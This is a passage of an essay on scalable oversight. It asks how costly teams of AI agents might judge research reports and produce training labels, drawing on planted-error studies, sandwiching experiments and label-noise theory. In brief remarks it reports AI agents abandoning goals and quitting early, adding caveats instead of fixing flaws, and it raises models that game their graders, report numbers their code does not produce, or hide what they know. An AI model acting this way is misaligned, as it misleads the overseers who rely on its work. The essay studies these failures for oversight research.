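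An experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a disputed argument in small pieces. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations from the review, and another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges had not read the review, and each judgement covered a single step of the argument, whereas the judge in an ordinary debate usually reads the entire exchange before deciding. The argument counted as valid only if every step seemed valid.

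When the judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the largest arguments, which had about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, in order to accept few false claims. Other rules gave accuracies as low as 55% on the same arguments. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and they tended to believe whatever they read.

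Ought also examined nine false claims that the method had accepted under one of these rules. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic approach to history. The supporting points therefore did not establish the claim, and the opposing expert could not explain why because the rules allowed only quotations. Agents debating a research report could write out such an objection, but they would still have to notice that something was missing, and the judge would have to recognise that it mattered.

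People who evaluate the same item can also share evidence through discussion. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts judged whether AI systems had met 365 requirements across 55 small programming tasks. They first worked separately, for 58 hours in total, and each pair disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the verdicts. They then spent another 28.5 hours presenting evidence to one another until they agreed on every verdict. For one of the AI systems, a single expert's original verdicts differed from the final ones on 23.8% of the requirements, while a majority vote differed on only 6%. Voting would therefore have made most of the corrections without the extra hours. Because the researchers treated the agreed verdicts as the truth, it is unclear whether the remaining changes were improvements.

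### Judges that look things up and run code

Zhuge and colleagues used the experts' verdicts as a standard for testing an automatic judge. Their judge maps a project's files, finds and reads those relevant to a requirement, and decides whether the system has met it. They compared it with an ordinary LLM judge that answers without these tools. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched the experts' final ones for three systems that write software, when the automatic judges could not see logs of the systems' work.

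| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLM judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Average single expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The ordinary judge's high score for MetaGPT means little, because that system met few requirements and a judge could do well by rejecting nearly everything. On the other two systems, the agent judge did far better than the ordinary judge and about as well as a single expert. This comparison may favour the experts, since each of them helped decide the final verdicts.

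Most of the improvement came from finding the right evidence. On OpenHands, the judge matched the experts on 65% of requirements when it could only answer questions. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76%, letting the judge read the files raised it to 82%, and letting it find the files relevant to each requirement raised it to 90%.

The researchers had also given the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but they removed it because one wrong verdict could lead to a chain of others. A team of agents that shares notes runs the same risk. One remedy would be to share raw evidence, such as a command and its output, and let each agent draw its own conclusion.

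The agent judge cost $30.58 for the whole evaluation, or at most 56 cents per task, and took about two hours. The ordinary judge cost nearly as much, $29.63, but took only 11 minutes. The experts' 86.5 hours would have cost about $1,300 even at $15 an hour, which is low pay for an expert.

Research projects are larger and cost more to grade. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide a successful replication into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 at the lowest level across all 20 papers. One might be that the agent has trained a certain model with the settings in the paper, and another that a certain change lowers the model's score.

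Grading starts on a fresh computer, which runs the submitted code and records the output. This makes it harder for an agent to report numbers that its code does not produce. For each requirement, an LLM judge selects the ten most relevant files and decides whether the submission meets the requirement. The final score is a weighted average of these verdicts. The requirements split a long investigation into hundreds of small questions, each of which an expert could answer in under 15 minutes. But the judge could miss a fault in a file it did not select, and unwritten requirements do not affect the score.

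Starace and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with human graders by an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at $66 per submission, while the larger o1 scored only 0.84 at $830. Human experts took tens of hours per submission, but the researchers still considered them more accurate. They had not tested the judge on submissions designed to fool it, which matters once a policy trains on the scores.

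Newer models agree more closely with people, at least on a simpler kind of item. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), LLM judges applied similar yes-or-no criteria to 30 research plans. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.937. The two human graders agreed with each other on 88.4% of the criteria, and a third settled the rest. Every model tested wrongly passed criteria more often than it wrongly failed them. A plan has no code to run, though, so these results give little evidence of whether the judges would catch a mistake in a finished analysis.

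PaperBench also depends on people to decide what to check. They took several weeks per paper to write the requirements, and the graders knew which results to expect. For a new research report, the lead agent would have to write its own requirements without knowing whether the report's conclusion is true.

### How reliable long AI work is

A team's verdict depends on agents completing long tasks without supervision. The research organisation METR measures this ability with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts how often an AI agent succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

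According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a process with several stages. If a verdict needs five stages to go right and each does so 80% of the time, all five go right in only 33% of evaluations, unless later agents catch the earlier mistakes. Repeating a failed stage helps only some of the time. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

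METR also distinguishes one long task from many short ones, so solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the work in evaluating a report consists of short, separate tasks, such as recomputing 40 numbers. Deciding whether the whole argument holds together is a single longer task, and less like the tasks METR uses, which have clear goals that a program can score.

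METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that agents perform substantially worse when people grade their code as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. Researchers ran the tests on code that agents had written and reviewed a sample of it by hand. An agent evaluating a report could likewise deliver every output its instructions ask for and still investigate poorly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work closer to a day-long evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The original authors graded the agent's two papers as conference submissions and gave them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

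The agents did all the engineering without help, which suggests that an evaluating team could rerun a report's analysis. They were much worse at judging the value of their results. They tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents could see how much they had left. A laboratory that pays for a day of investigation may therefore get much less than a day's work if it lets the agents decide when to stop.

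The results were more favourable for AI reviewers. The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for criticism, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the research. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but both papers were poor, so this does not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

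These results are early evidence because they cover only two papers. The human graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

### What developers have used for training

Press reports have linked OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier", a language model that reportedly checks another model's answers by researching them in various sources. Its grades then serve as a training signal. Some readers have inferred that the grader gets more computing time, information and tools than the model it grades. The evidence for this is thin, because the accounts are second-hand, the technical details are unclear, and the journalists may have misunderstood the method. Even if the inference is right, the costly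 grader's output would train the policy directly instead of training a cheap evaluator first.

No published system seems to have had teams of agents spend a day on each item to label training data, although a company could do this without announcing it. Zhuge et al., Starace et al. and Barkallah et al. used their judges to evaluate work and did not train a cheaper model on the verdicts.

*SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does train such an evaluator, but its labels took far less work to produce because they required no team of agents and no new investigation. The researchers, at Huawei, wanted to grade each step an AI agent takes when searching the web for an answer. They had DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, rate each step five times and took the majority rating. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to give similar ratings. To improve the labels,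 they also discarded searches whose average rating conflicted with whether the final answer was correct. A laboratory grading research reports could not filter its labels this way, because it would have no answer key.

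## How to tell that the costly verdict is better

Without an answer key, a laboratory cannot see directly whether 50 agents judge research reports better than one quick reader does, and a higher price doesn't show that they do. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. A commercial tool that cost about $50 a paper caught 57 of the errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 at 30 cents a paper. If costly verdicts are no better than cheap ones, the laboratory gains nothing by training a cheap evaluator on them.

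The laboratory therefore has to compare the team with a quick judge on the same items. When the verdict is pass or fail, only the items on which the two disagree matter, because exactly one of them is right on each. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 reports, and the team is right on 15 of those. If the two were equally good, the team would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. With 25 reports, the team might be right on four of five disagreements, but it would do at least that well by chance about 19% of the time, so a test on a few dozen costly evaluations can easily be inconclusive.

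### Known answers and planted errors

The most direct test uses items whose right verdict the laboratory knows and the agents do not, such as reports whose main result other researchers have since tried to reproduce. But agents that can search the web might find the answer, or the model might have seen it in training. The test also covers only flaws that somebody has found, so a team could do well on it and still miss the kinds of flaws that everyone misses. Barkallah and colleagues, for instance, used mathematics papers whose authors had eventually noticed their own mistakes.

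A laboratory can make its own answer key for new items by planting errors in them. Litvak altered or deleted passages in his ten papers, and a language model matched each reviewer's comments to the planted errors. His first set was too easy for the models, so for the final set he also removed information that a careful reviewer would ask for, such as the method used to calculate a paper's main measure.

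The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times found no new errors. Pooling findings from all the general-purpose models raised the total to 91, and adding two commercial tools raised it to 93. The $50 tool added more than any other system to what the best model had found, so it was useful alongside that model, though a poor choice on its own. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results with papers from eight subject areas. Their best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

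Litvak counted only the errors caught. GPT-5.5's best run made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't count as catches were justified. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch nearly every error but be useless as a source of labels. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed errors and false alarms. The researchers planted 90 errors to see how many an AI reviewer missed, and people checked whether each of the 316 faults it reported in 60 published papers was real.

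Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both misses and false alarms on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Each system also reviewed clean copies. The researchers had built one of the systems, Skepthical, in which separate agents read the cited papers, run code on the numbers, check equations with algebra software and look for other faults. The table shows the share of planted errors that five of the systems caught.

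| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| The same model and prompt, with tools | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one call, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one call, shorter prompt | 68.9% | 76.1% |

Extra work helped in astrophysics. Claude caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors with tools than without them, and 16 points more of the mathematical errors. Skepthical, which downloads the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude could have downloaded the papers too, but it never did, so a laboratory that wants its agents to check sources should require it. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, none of these gains was statistically significant.

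Even in astrophysics, a shorter prompt brought GPT-5.5 within 1.7 points of Skepthical. A laboratory has to give the quick judge a good prompt before comparing it with the team, or it may credit the team with an improvement that a better prompt could have produced at almost no cost. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, so some of its lead over a single model may come from combining different models.

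On the clean copies, AI graders judged 2.8% of Skepthical's objections clearly false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. For single models with the long prompt, the figure ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. However, the graders used Skepthical's own mathematics module to check the mathematical objections, which may have favoured Skepthical. The human check of the grading covered only the errors caught in one paper.

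Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. A planted error tends to contradict the sound paper around it, whereas an author's misconception can run consistently through a whole report. A score out of 10 for a research report also depends on whether its findings matter and whether its experiments are adequate, which Zubeldia and colleagues left out because both are much harder to measure.

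### Experts, later outcomes and larger budgets

Experts with ample time can judge those broader qualities. To save their time, the laboratory can send them only the items on which the team and the quick judge disagree, without revealing the source of each verdict. But experts also make mistakes. Zhuge and colleagues' three experts often disagreed even about small programming tasks, and Greenblatt expects that checking a large conceptual project would take people many months.

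The team may also have found something the experts overlooked. Suppose the experts pass the report on the new training method, and the team fails it because copies of the test questions are in the training data. If the laboratory treats the experts' verdict as correct, it will record the team's discovery as an error. It can instead show the experts the team's evidence and let them change their minds. This works well when the evidence is an experiment the experts can repeat. If the evidence is a long argument, they may change their minds only because the team was persuasive.

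Some verdicts become checkable later. If a report claims that a training method will work on larger models, somebody may try it within a year. The laboratory can ask the team for a probability and score it once the result is in. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many claims, a lower score is better. If the team gave the claim a 20% chance, the quick judge gave it 70% and the method fails, the team scores 0.04 and the judge 0.49. Any single result could be luck.

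Carlsmith points out that long-term outcomes are slow to arrive and scarce, which makes them hard to train on. Testing an evaluation procedure takes fewer outcomes than training a model does, but the laboratory may have replaced the team's models before the results arrive. The laboratory could avoid the wait by using older claims, as long as the agents don't know and can't look up what happened. Checking a report against outcomes also tests its conclusion rather than its reasoning, and a careless report can be right by chance.

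The laboratory can test the costly verdict without experts or outcomes by repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. It gives the team two hours on each report, then four, eight and sixteen, and records how many verdicts change at each step. If almost none change after eight hours, longer evaluations of the same kind are probably a waste of money.

Settled verdicts can still be wrong, as Zhao and colleagues' majority answers to contest problems often were. Agents may also stop investigating early, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. A verdict can also stay the same for a long time and then jump. For example, the score for the report on the training method might stay at 7 until an agent reads the data preparation script, and then fall to 3.

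Litvak's results show that what the laboratory adds also matters. Repeated runs of one model suggested that no errors were left, but the other models found 20 more. A laboratory should try different models and tools, as well as spend more hours, before it concludes that a verdict has settled.

### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching, which tests a whole method of oversight. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help until they are satisfied with the result. Experts then judge how well they did. A laboratory could similarly have people with no training in biology direct the 50 agents in evaluating biology reports, then compare the resulting verdicts with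 those of biologists.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with a chat model of the time. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. The table shows how many questions they got right.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
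|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, and closed almost 40% of the gap between the model's best result and the experts' result. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

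They were worse at knowing when they had succeeded. On the exam questions where the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Non-experts who direct a team of agents would also have to decide when to trust the team's verdict without an expert to ask.

The experiment was also easier than the original design. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could see which strategies worked. The researchers excluded one person in each group of five, who had done far better alone than the model. They also used existing answer keys and estimates instead of recruiting experts. The expert figure for the stories comes from people who had no time limit.

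Planted errors can provide the answer key for a similar experiment. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study in which machine-learning researchers have an hour to look for 36 planted errors in a paper written by AI agents. All the researchers get the paper and its code, but only some get an AI agent that helps them audit the work. Any difference between the two groups would show what the agent adds to expert review.

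Bowman and colleagues hope that developers can refine a method on tasks like these until it works on the first attempt, then use it where no expert can check the result. A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* predicted that the most likely failure in such efforts would be a model producing work that looks good to its human supervisors but isn't. Experts can catch this in a sandwiching experiment, but they couldn't once AI systems work beyond the experts' level.

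### Work that has no answer key

Carlsmith divides research by how people can grade it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Empirical science raises vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but researchers can usually test an interpretation with further experiments or check part of it formally. Judging gets harder as experiments and formal checks become less useful. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

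Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research. It includes philosophy, futurism, some political debate and parts of alignment research, such as overall strategies and accounts of how AI could cause harm. People can only argue about these topics and never see the right answer. He considers their record fairly weak because so many disagreements persist.

A reader of his essay suggested a social reason for this. In biology, a few people may work out the truth from hints and then gather evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive, along with the reputations of the people who hold them. If that is right, a laboratory would struggle even to identify the experts whose verdicts its team should match.

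Most of the tests above are therefore weak for conceptual work. A laboratory can plant a contradiction in a philosophical report, but this only tests whether the team notices slips, and a report without slips can still have a wrong thesis. No later event will settle whether the thesis is right, and a sandwiching experiment would need experts who agree on the answer.

Empirical work can depend on the same kind of thinking. Another reader had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating both measurements would only confirm them, but the reader thought one rested on an unstated false assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can test a claim, and that an experiment could probably test this explanation once somebody proposed it. But a team evaluating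 a report would have to come up with the explanation on its own.

Adding more agents may not help if none of them understands the subject. In Carlsmith's string theory example, splitting the evaluation shortens each crowd worker's job, but some part of the evaluation still requires understanding string theory. Carlsmith worries that human string theorists could be equally unable to evaluate the work if AI systems produced string theory far beyond human ability.

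He replies that developers at first need to judge only work at the level of the best human experts, where some people can still check at least a sample of the team's verdicts. This reply is strongest for empirical and mathematical work. In conceptual research, where experts disagree, it is unclear whose standard the team would have to meet.

### When the team finds nothing missing

The reader with the two measurements also objected that a person can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper lacks a key idea if the system names the idea, but cannot check a claim that nothing is missing. The reader had already seen language models praise an explanation and overlook a basic confusion in it.

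This affects every high score a team gives. A score of 3 out of 10 can come with a corrected experiment that anyone can rerun, but a score of 9 rests largely on 50 agents having looked for serious problems and found none.

One reply was that developers could train a model intensively to raise useful considerations and hope that it covers enough of them. The objector answered that nobody could check whether it had, and that such training already tends to teach models to exploit flaws in their grading. Carlsmith replied that other fields have much the same problem, unless the AI is deliberately hiding what it knows. For instance, developers who ask an AI for a more efficient model design can test its suggestions, but they still have to get it to make good ones. The objector largely agreed, adding that if training fails to make AI systems good at conceptual work, it would probably fail for ordinary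 science too.

Carlsmith's reply makes alignment research look less exceptional, but it does not make the labels safer, because a verdict that a report is sound is wrong if the team overlooked a fatal gap. A new model design, by contrast, can be useful even if the AI overlooked a better one.

Current systems seem to have particular trouble with omissions. In Litvak's experiment, all seven errors that no reviewer caught were deletions he had made. In one paper, he removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. None of the systems' reviews mentioned that unfavourable results might have been left out. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they were given the original document. People have this trouble too. The judges in Ought's experiment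 accepted false claims mostly because they did not notice missing evidence.

A laboratory can use planted omissions to estimate what a clean verdict is worth. Suppose half of all reports lack something essential, and the team notices 70% of these gaps but also wrongly objects to 10% of complete reports. If it finds nothing missing, the chance that the report has a gap is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

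If the team never notices gaps of this kind, the chance stays slightly above 50%, no matter how long the team searched. And a laboratory can plant only the omissions it thinks of.

### Whether skill carries over to uncheckable questions

A more hopeful view is that AI systems that learn to judge well where people can check them will also judge well elsewhere. Researchers call one version of this easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trained on easier problems that people can grade also handles harder ones that they cannot. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. A laboratory can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If the model does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

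In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog applies the same hope to philosophy. The post describes a plan by Carl Shulman in which developers build several superintelligent AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. The developers see which systems do best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems the uncheckable ones. Similarly, a laboratory could test different designs for its team of agents on planted errors and forecasts, then have the winning team evaluate philosophical reports.

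Bentham's Bulldog also draws an analogy with human evolution, which did not select people for true philosophical beliefs, though general reasoning ability seems to have given them some anyway. The post gives perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is a guess about what is possible, so it provides little support for relying on such judges soon.

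The post acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may require the right starting intuitions. Careful reflection could also make a system's beliefs consistent without making them true. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects skills from mathematics, law and forecasting to be useful in philosophy. But he notes that people can practise evaluating forecasts on older or shorter-term ones whose results are known, whereas philosophy never provides such results. Some ethical questions may not have an objective answer. For those questions, an AI system would have to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which training on objective questions might not teach.

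The available evidence is indirect. Both writers think current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates, though Bentham's Bulldog ranks them below doctoral students. These models were also trained on a great deal of human philosophy, so their ability may not have come from training on checkable questions.

Zubeldia and colleagues' results give some support to choosing judges by how well they do in other fields. With either prompt, GPT-5.5 caught the most errors in both fields, followed by Claude and then Gemini. But the detection rates were less consistent across fields than the ranking. With the same long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning and only 18% in astrophysics. Philosophy differs from both fields much more than they differ from each other.

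Other results suggest that models can develop checkable skills without developing skills that are harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much better at engineering than at judging their own results, and the model that Greenblatt tried tended to skip work that a program could not easily check. Neither case was a direct test of whether training on checkable questions improves judgement on uncheckable ones.

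The test with physics problems also has a weakness, which another reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out for alignment research. A model may learn to recognise good work, or only work that looks good to the people grading it. Either kind of model could score well on levels 1 and 2, and the difference might matter only on level 3, where nobody can grade the answers. To tell the two apart earlier, a laboratory would need level 2 problems with wrong answers that reliably fool its graders, and an independent source for the right answers.

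## Which items to label, in what form and at what cost

Suppose the laboratory has concluded from its tests that the team of 50 agents judges reports better than a quick judge does. It still has to decide how many of the team's verdicts to buy, because one costs as much as thousands of quick verdicts, and a cheap evaluator can learn from either kind. It also has to choose which reports the team should investigate and what to keep from each investigation besides the score.

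### A few good labels or many mediocre ones

A better label is worth a high price only if it removes errors that a laboratory can't outweigh by buying more labels. Random errors can be outweighed this way, and Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out roughly how many more labels that takes. In their model, each label is wrong with probability e, which is below one half and does not depend on the item. The learner picks, from a list of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

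A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of items disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. This happens at a rate of

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction e of the labels. The gap between it and the bad rule is d(1 − 2e), which shrinks as the labels get noisier. Detecting a gap between two rates takes a number of examples that grows as one over the square of the gap, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as

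1 / (1 − 2e)².

At an error rate of 5%, the learner needs about 1.2 times as many labels as it would without errors. At 30% it needs about 6.3 times as many, and at 45% it needs 100 times as many.

By this formula, one label with a 5% error rate is worth about five labels with a 30% error rate. If the better label costs more than five times as much, the laboratory gets more value for its money from the worse ones. Greater accuracy alone will almost never justify paying for a team of agents that costs 2,000 times as much as a quick judge. Even if the team never made a mistake, the quick judge would have to be wrong 48.9% of the time, close to random guessing, for one of the team's labels to be worth 2,000 quick ones.

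Taking a majority vote on each report is also a poor use of money if the errors are random and there are plenty of reports. A majority of three independent judges who are each wrong 30% of the time is wrong 21.6% of the time. The laboratory then needs 3.1 times as many labels as it would without errors, and each label takes three verdicts, so it needs 9.3 times as many verdicts. With one verdict per report, it needs only 6.3 times as many. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who showed that, under particular assumptions about comparisons between two options, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. In a search-engine experiment in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), marking one relevant passage for every query also gave better rankings than marking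 several passages for fewer queries, with the same total number of labels.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of the item. If the quick judge passes every report whose flaw shows up only in the code, extra labels give the cheap evaluator more examples of such reports passing. Angluin and Laird mention the extreme case, where an adversary chooses the errors. Kearns and Li showed that once the adversary's error rate reaches the level of error the learner is allowed, no method is guaranteed to succeed for a wide range of problems, however many examples it gets. More labels do not remove a quick judge's recurring mistakes either, even though the judge is not an adversary.

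The laboratory therefore has to justify a very expensive label by the systematic errors the label removes. For example, the team found copies of the test questions in the training data, a problem that a judge reading only the report would miss every time.

Replacing faulty labels can make a trained model much more accurate. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes training two copies of a small model on a clinical benchmark, one with the original labels and one with recomputed labels. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on 50 test cases that physicians had labelled. The copy trained on the recomputed labels reached 51.9%, and the other reached 38.4%. The choice of labels mattered less on the remaining cases, where the two sets mostly agreed.

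The laboratory can also combine the two kinds of label. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using 500 examples with trusted labels, and had it label more examples. Training on its labels worked about as well as training on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 trusted ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), each AI labeller instead received up to eight trusted examples along with the pair of answers it had to judge. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a small set of true labels is usually better used to correct the scores of a whole panel of judges than to find the most accurate judges. None of these methods can teach the cheap labellers about a kind of flaw that the trusted examples do not contain.

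### What the labels cost

Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 costly labels, trains one cheap evaluator on them and uses it to grade 10 million reports. The following prices are invented, but they show how the cost divides among these three steps.

| Expense | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly labels | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Training the cheap evaluator | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
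| Cheap verdicts | 10 million | $0.02 | $200,000 |
| Whole scheme | | | $2,250,000 |

Sending all 10 million reports to the team would cost $20 billion, almost 9,000 times as much as the scheme. Labels account for 89% of the scheme's cost. Doubling their number would add $2 million, compared with $200,000 for doubling the number of cheap verdicts.

Two cents is a realistic price for a quick reading. Lail and Markham list developers' 2026 prices per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. A 20-page report is about 13,000 tokens. If the judge writes a 1,000-token reply, a verdict costs about 1.4 cents with the smaller model and 4.8 cents with the larger one.

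The price of the costly label is less certain. At $2,000 per label, each of the 50 agents could spend $40. At GPT-5.4's prices, that would pay for reading 8 million tokens and writing 1.3 million. An agent that rereads 80,000 tokens of notes and code at every step would use up the reading budget in 100 steps, unless repeated text were discounted. Kirgis and colleagues allowed their research agent $500 a day. If each of the 50 agents spent that much on a report, the report would cost $25,000 and the 1,000 labels would cost $25 million.

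Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of running a model with a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. At those rates, a $2,000 evaluation would cost between about $2 and $222 a year later. He said it was unclear whether prices would keep falling so quickly. He also noted that reasoning models do better when more is spent on running them, so a laboratory may spend its savings on longer investigations. Falling prices are still a reason to buy labels in batches instead of all at once.

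Cheaper labels can also be good enough. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), researchers had a language model write 80 small programs that compare two answers, and used them to relabel 20,000 pairs that GPT-4 had already labelled. The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's. Reward models trained on them were competitive with those trained on GPT-4's labels on similar data, and scored about 4 points higher on a separate benchmark. A laboratory should therefore also train an evaluator on the cheapest plausible labels, and check how much the team's labels add.

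### Choosing the items

If the laboratory picked reports at random, it would spend much of its budget labeling reports that the cheap evaluator already judges correctly. The usual alternative is active learning, in which the current evaluator helps choose the next items to label.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, used this method to train a verifier for mathematical solutions. The verifier names the first wrong step of a solution, or says that there is none. The researchers ran it several times on each unlabelled solution and measured its consistency:

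consistency = runs that gave the most common answer / all runs.

If five of eight runs place the error at step 4, two place it at step 6 and one detects no error, the consistency is 5/8, or 0.625. Experts labelled the solutions with the lowest consistency, then the researchers retrained the verifier and used the new version to choose the next batch. They collected more than 40,000 expert labels this way. On their own test set, the verifier's F1 score for detecting whether a solution had an error was 75.5 before training, then 75.4, 79.0 and 83.1. The early labels did not raise the score, and the later gains came from having more labels as well as from choosing them well.

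This method selects items on which the evaluator's scores vary, so it misses those on which the evaluator is consistently wrong. For example, an evaluator that always overrates reports with long limitations sections would have high consistency on them. Lail and Markham found that the scatter of a judge's scores predicted its mistakes only weakly. A randomly chosen mistaken case had larger scatter than a randomly chosen correct one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because consistent scores can still be wrong, Wu and colleagues also had experts label a small share of high-consistency solutions.

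Disagreement between judges also helps identify reports worth labeling. If one model gives a report 8 and another gives it 3, at least one is far off, and the team's verdict will show which. But judges that share an error will agree, so this method misses the same kind of report that a vote gets wrong.

The laboratory also needs labels for the policy's newest reports. As the policy trains, its reports may become unlike any in the original training set, and the evaluator's accuracy on old reports is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The newest reports with the highest scores are especially important to label, because training will push the policy to write more like them.

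Whatever the mix, some of the reports should be chosen at random. Suppose the laboratory investigates 600 reports on which the evaluator is unsure, 200 of the policy's newest reports and 200 random ones. The evaluator's error rate on the first 600 would be far higher than its overall error rate, because the laboratory picked them for being difficult. Only the random 200 would give a fair estimate of the overall rate, as long as the laboratory measures the evaluator's errors on them before using them for training.

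### What to store with each item

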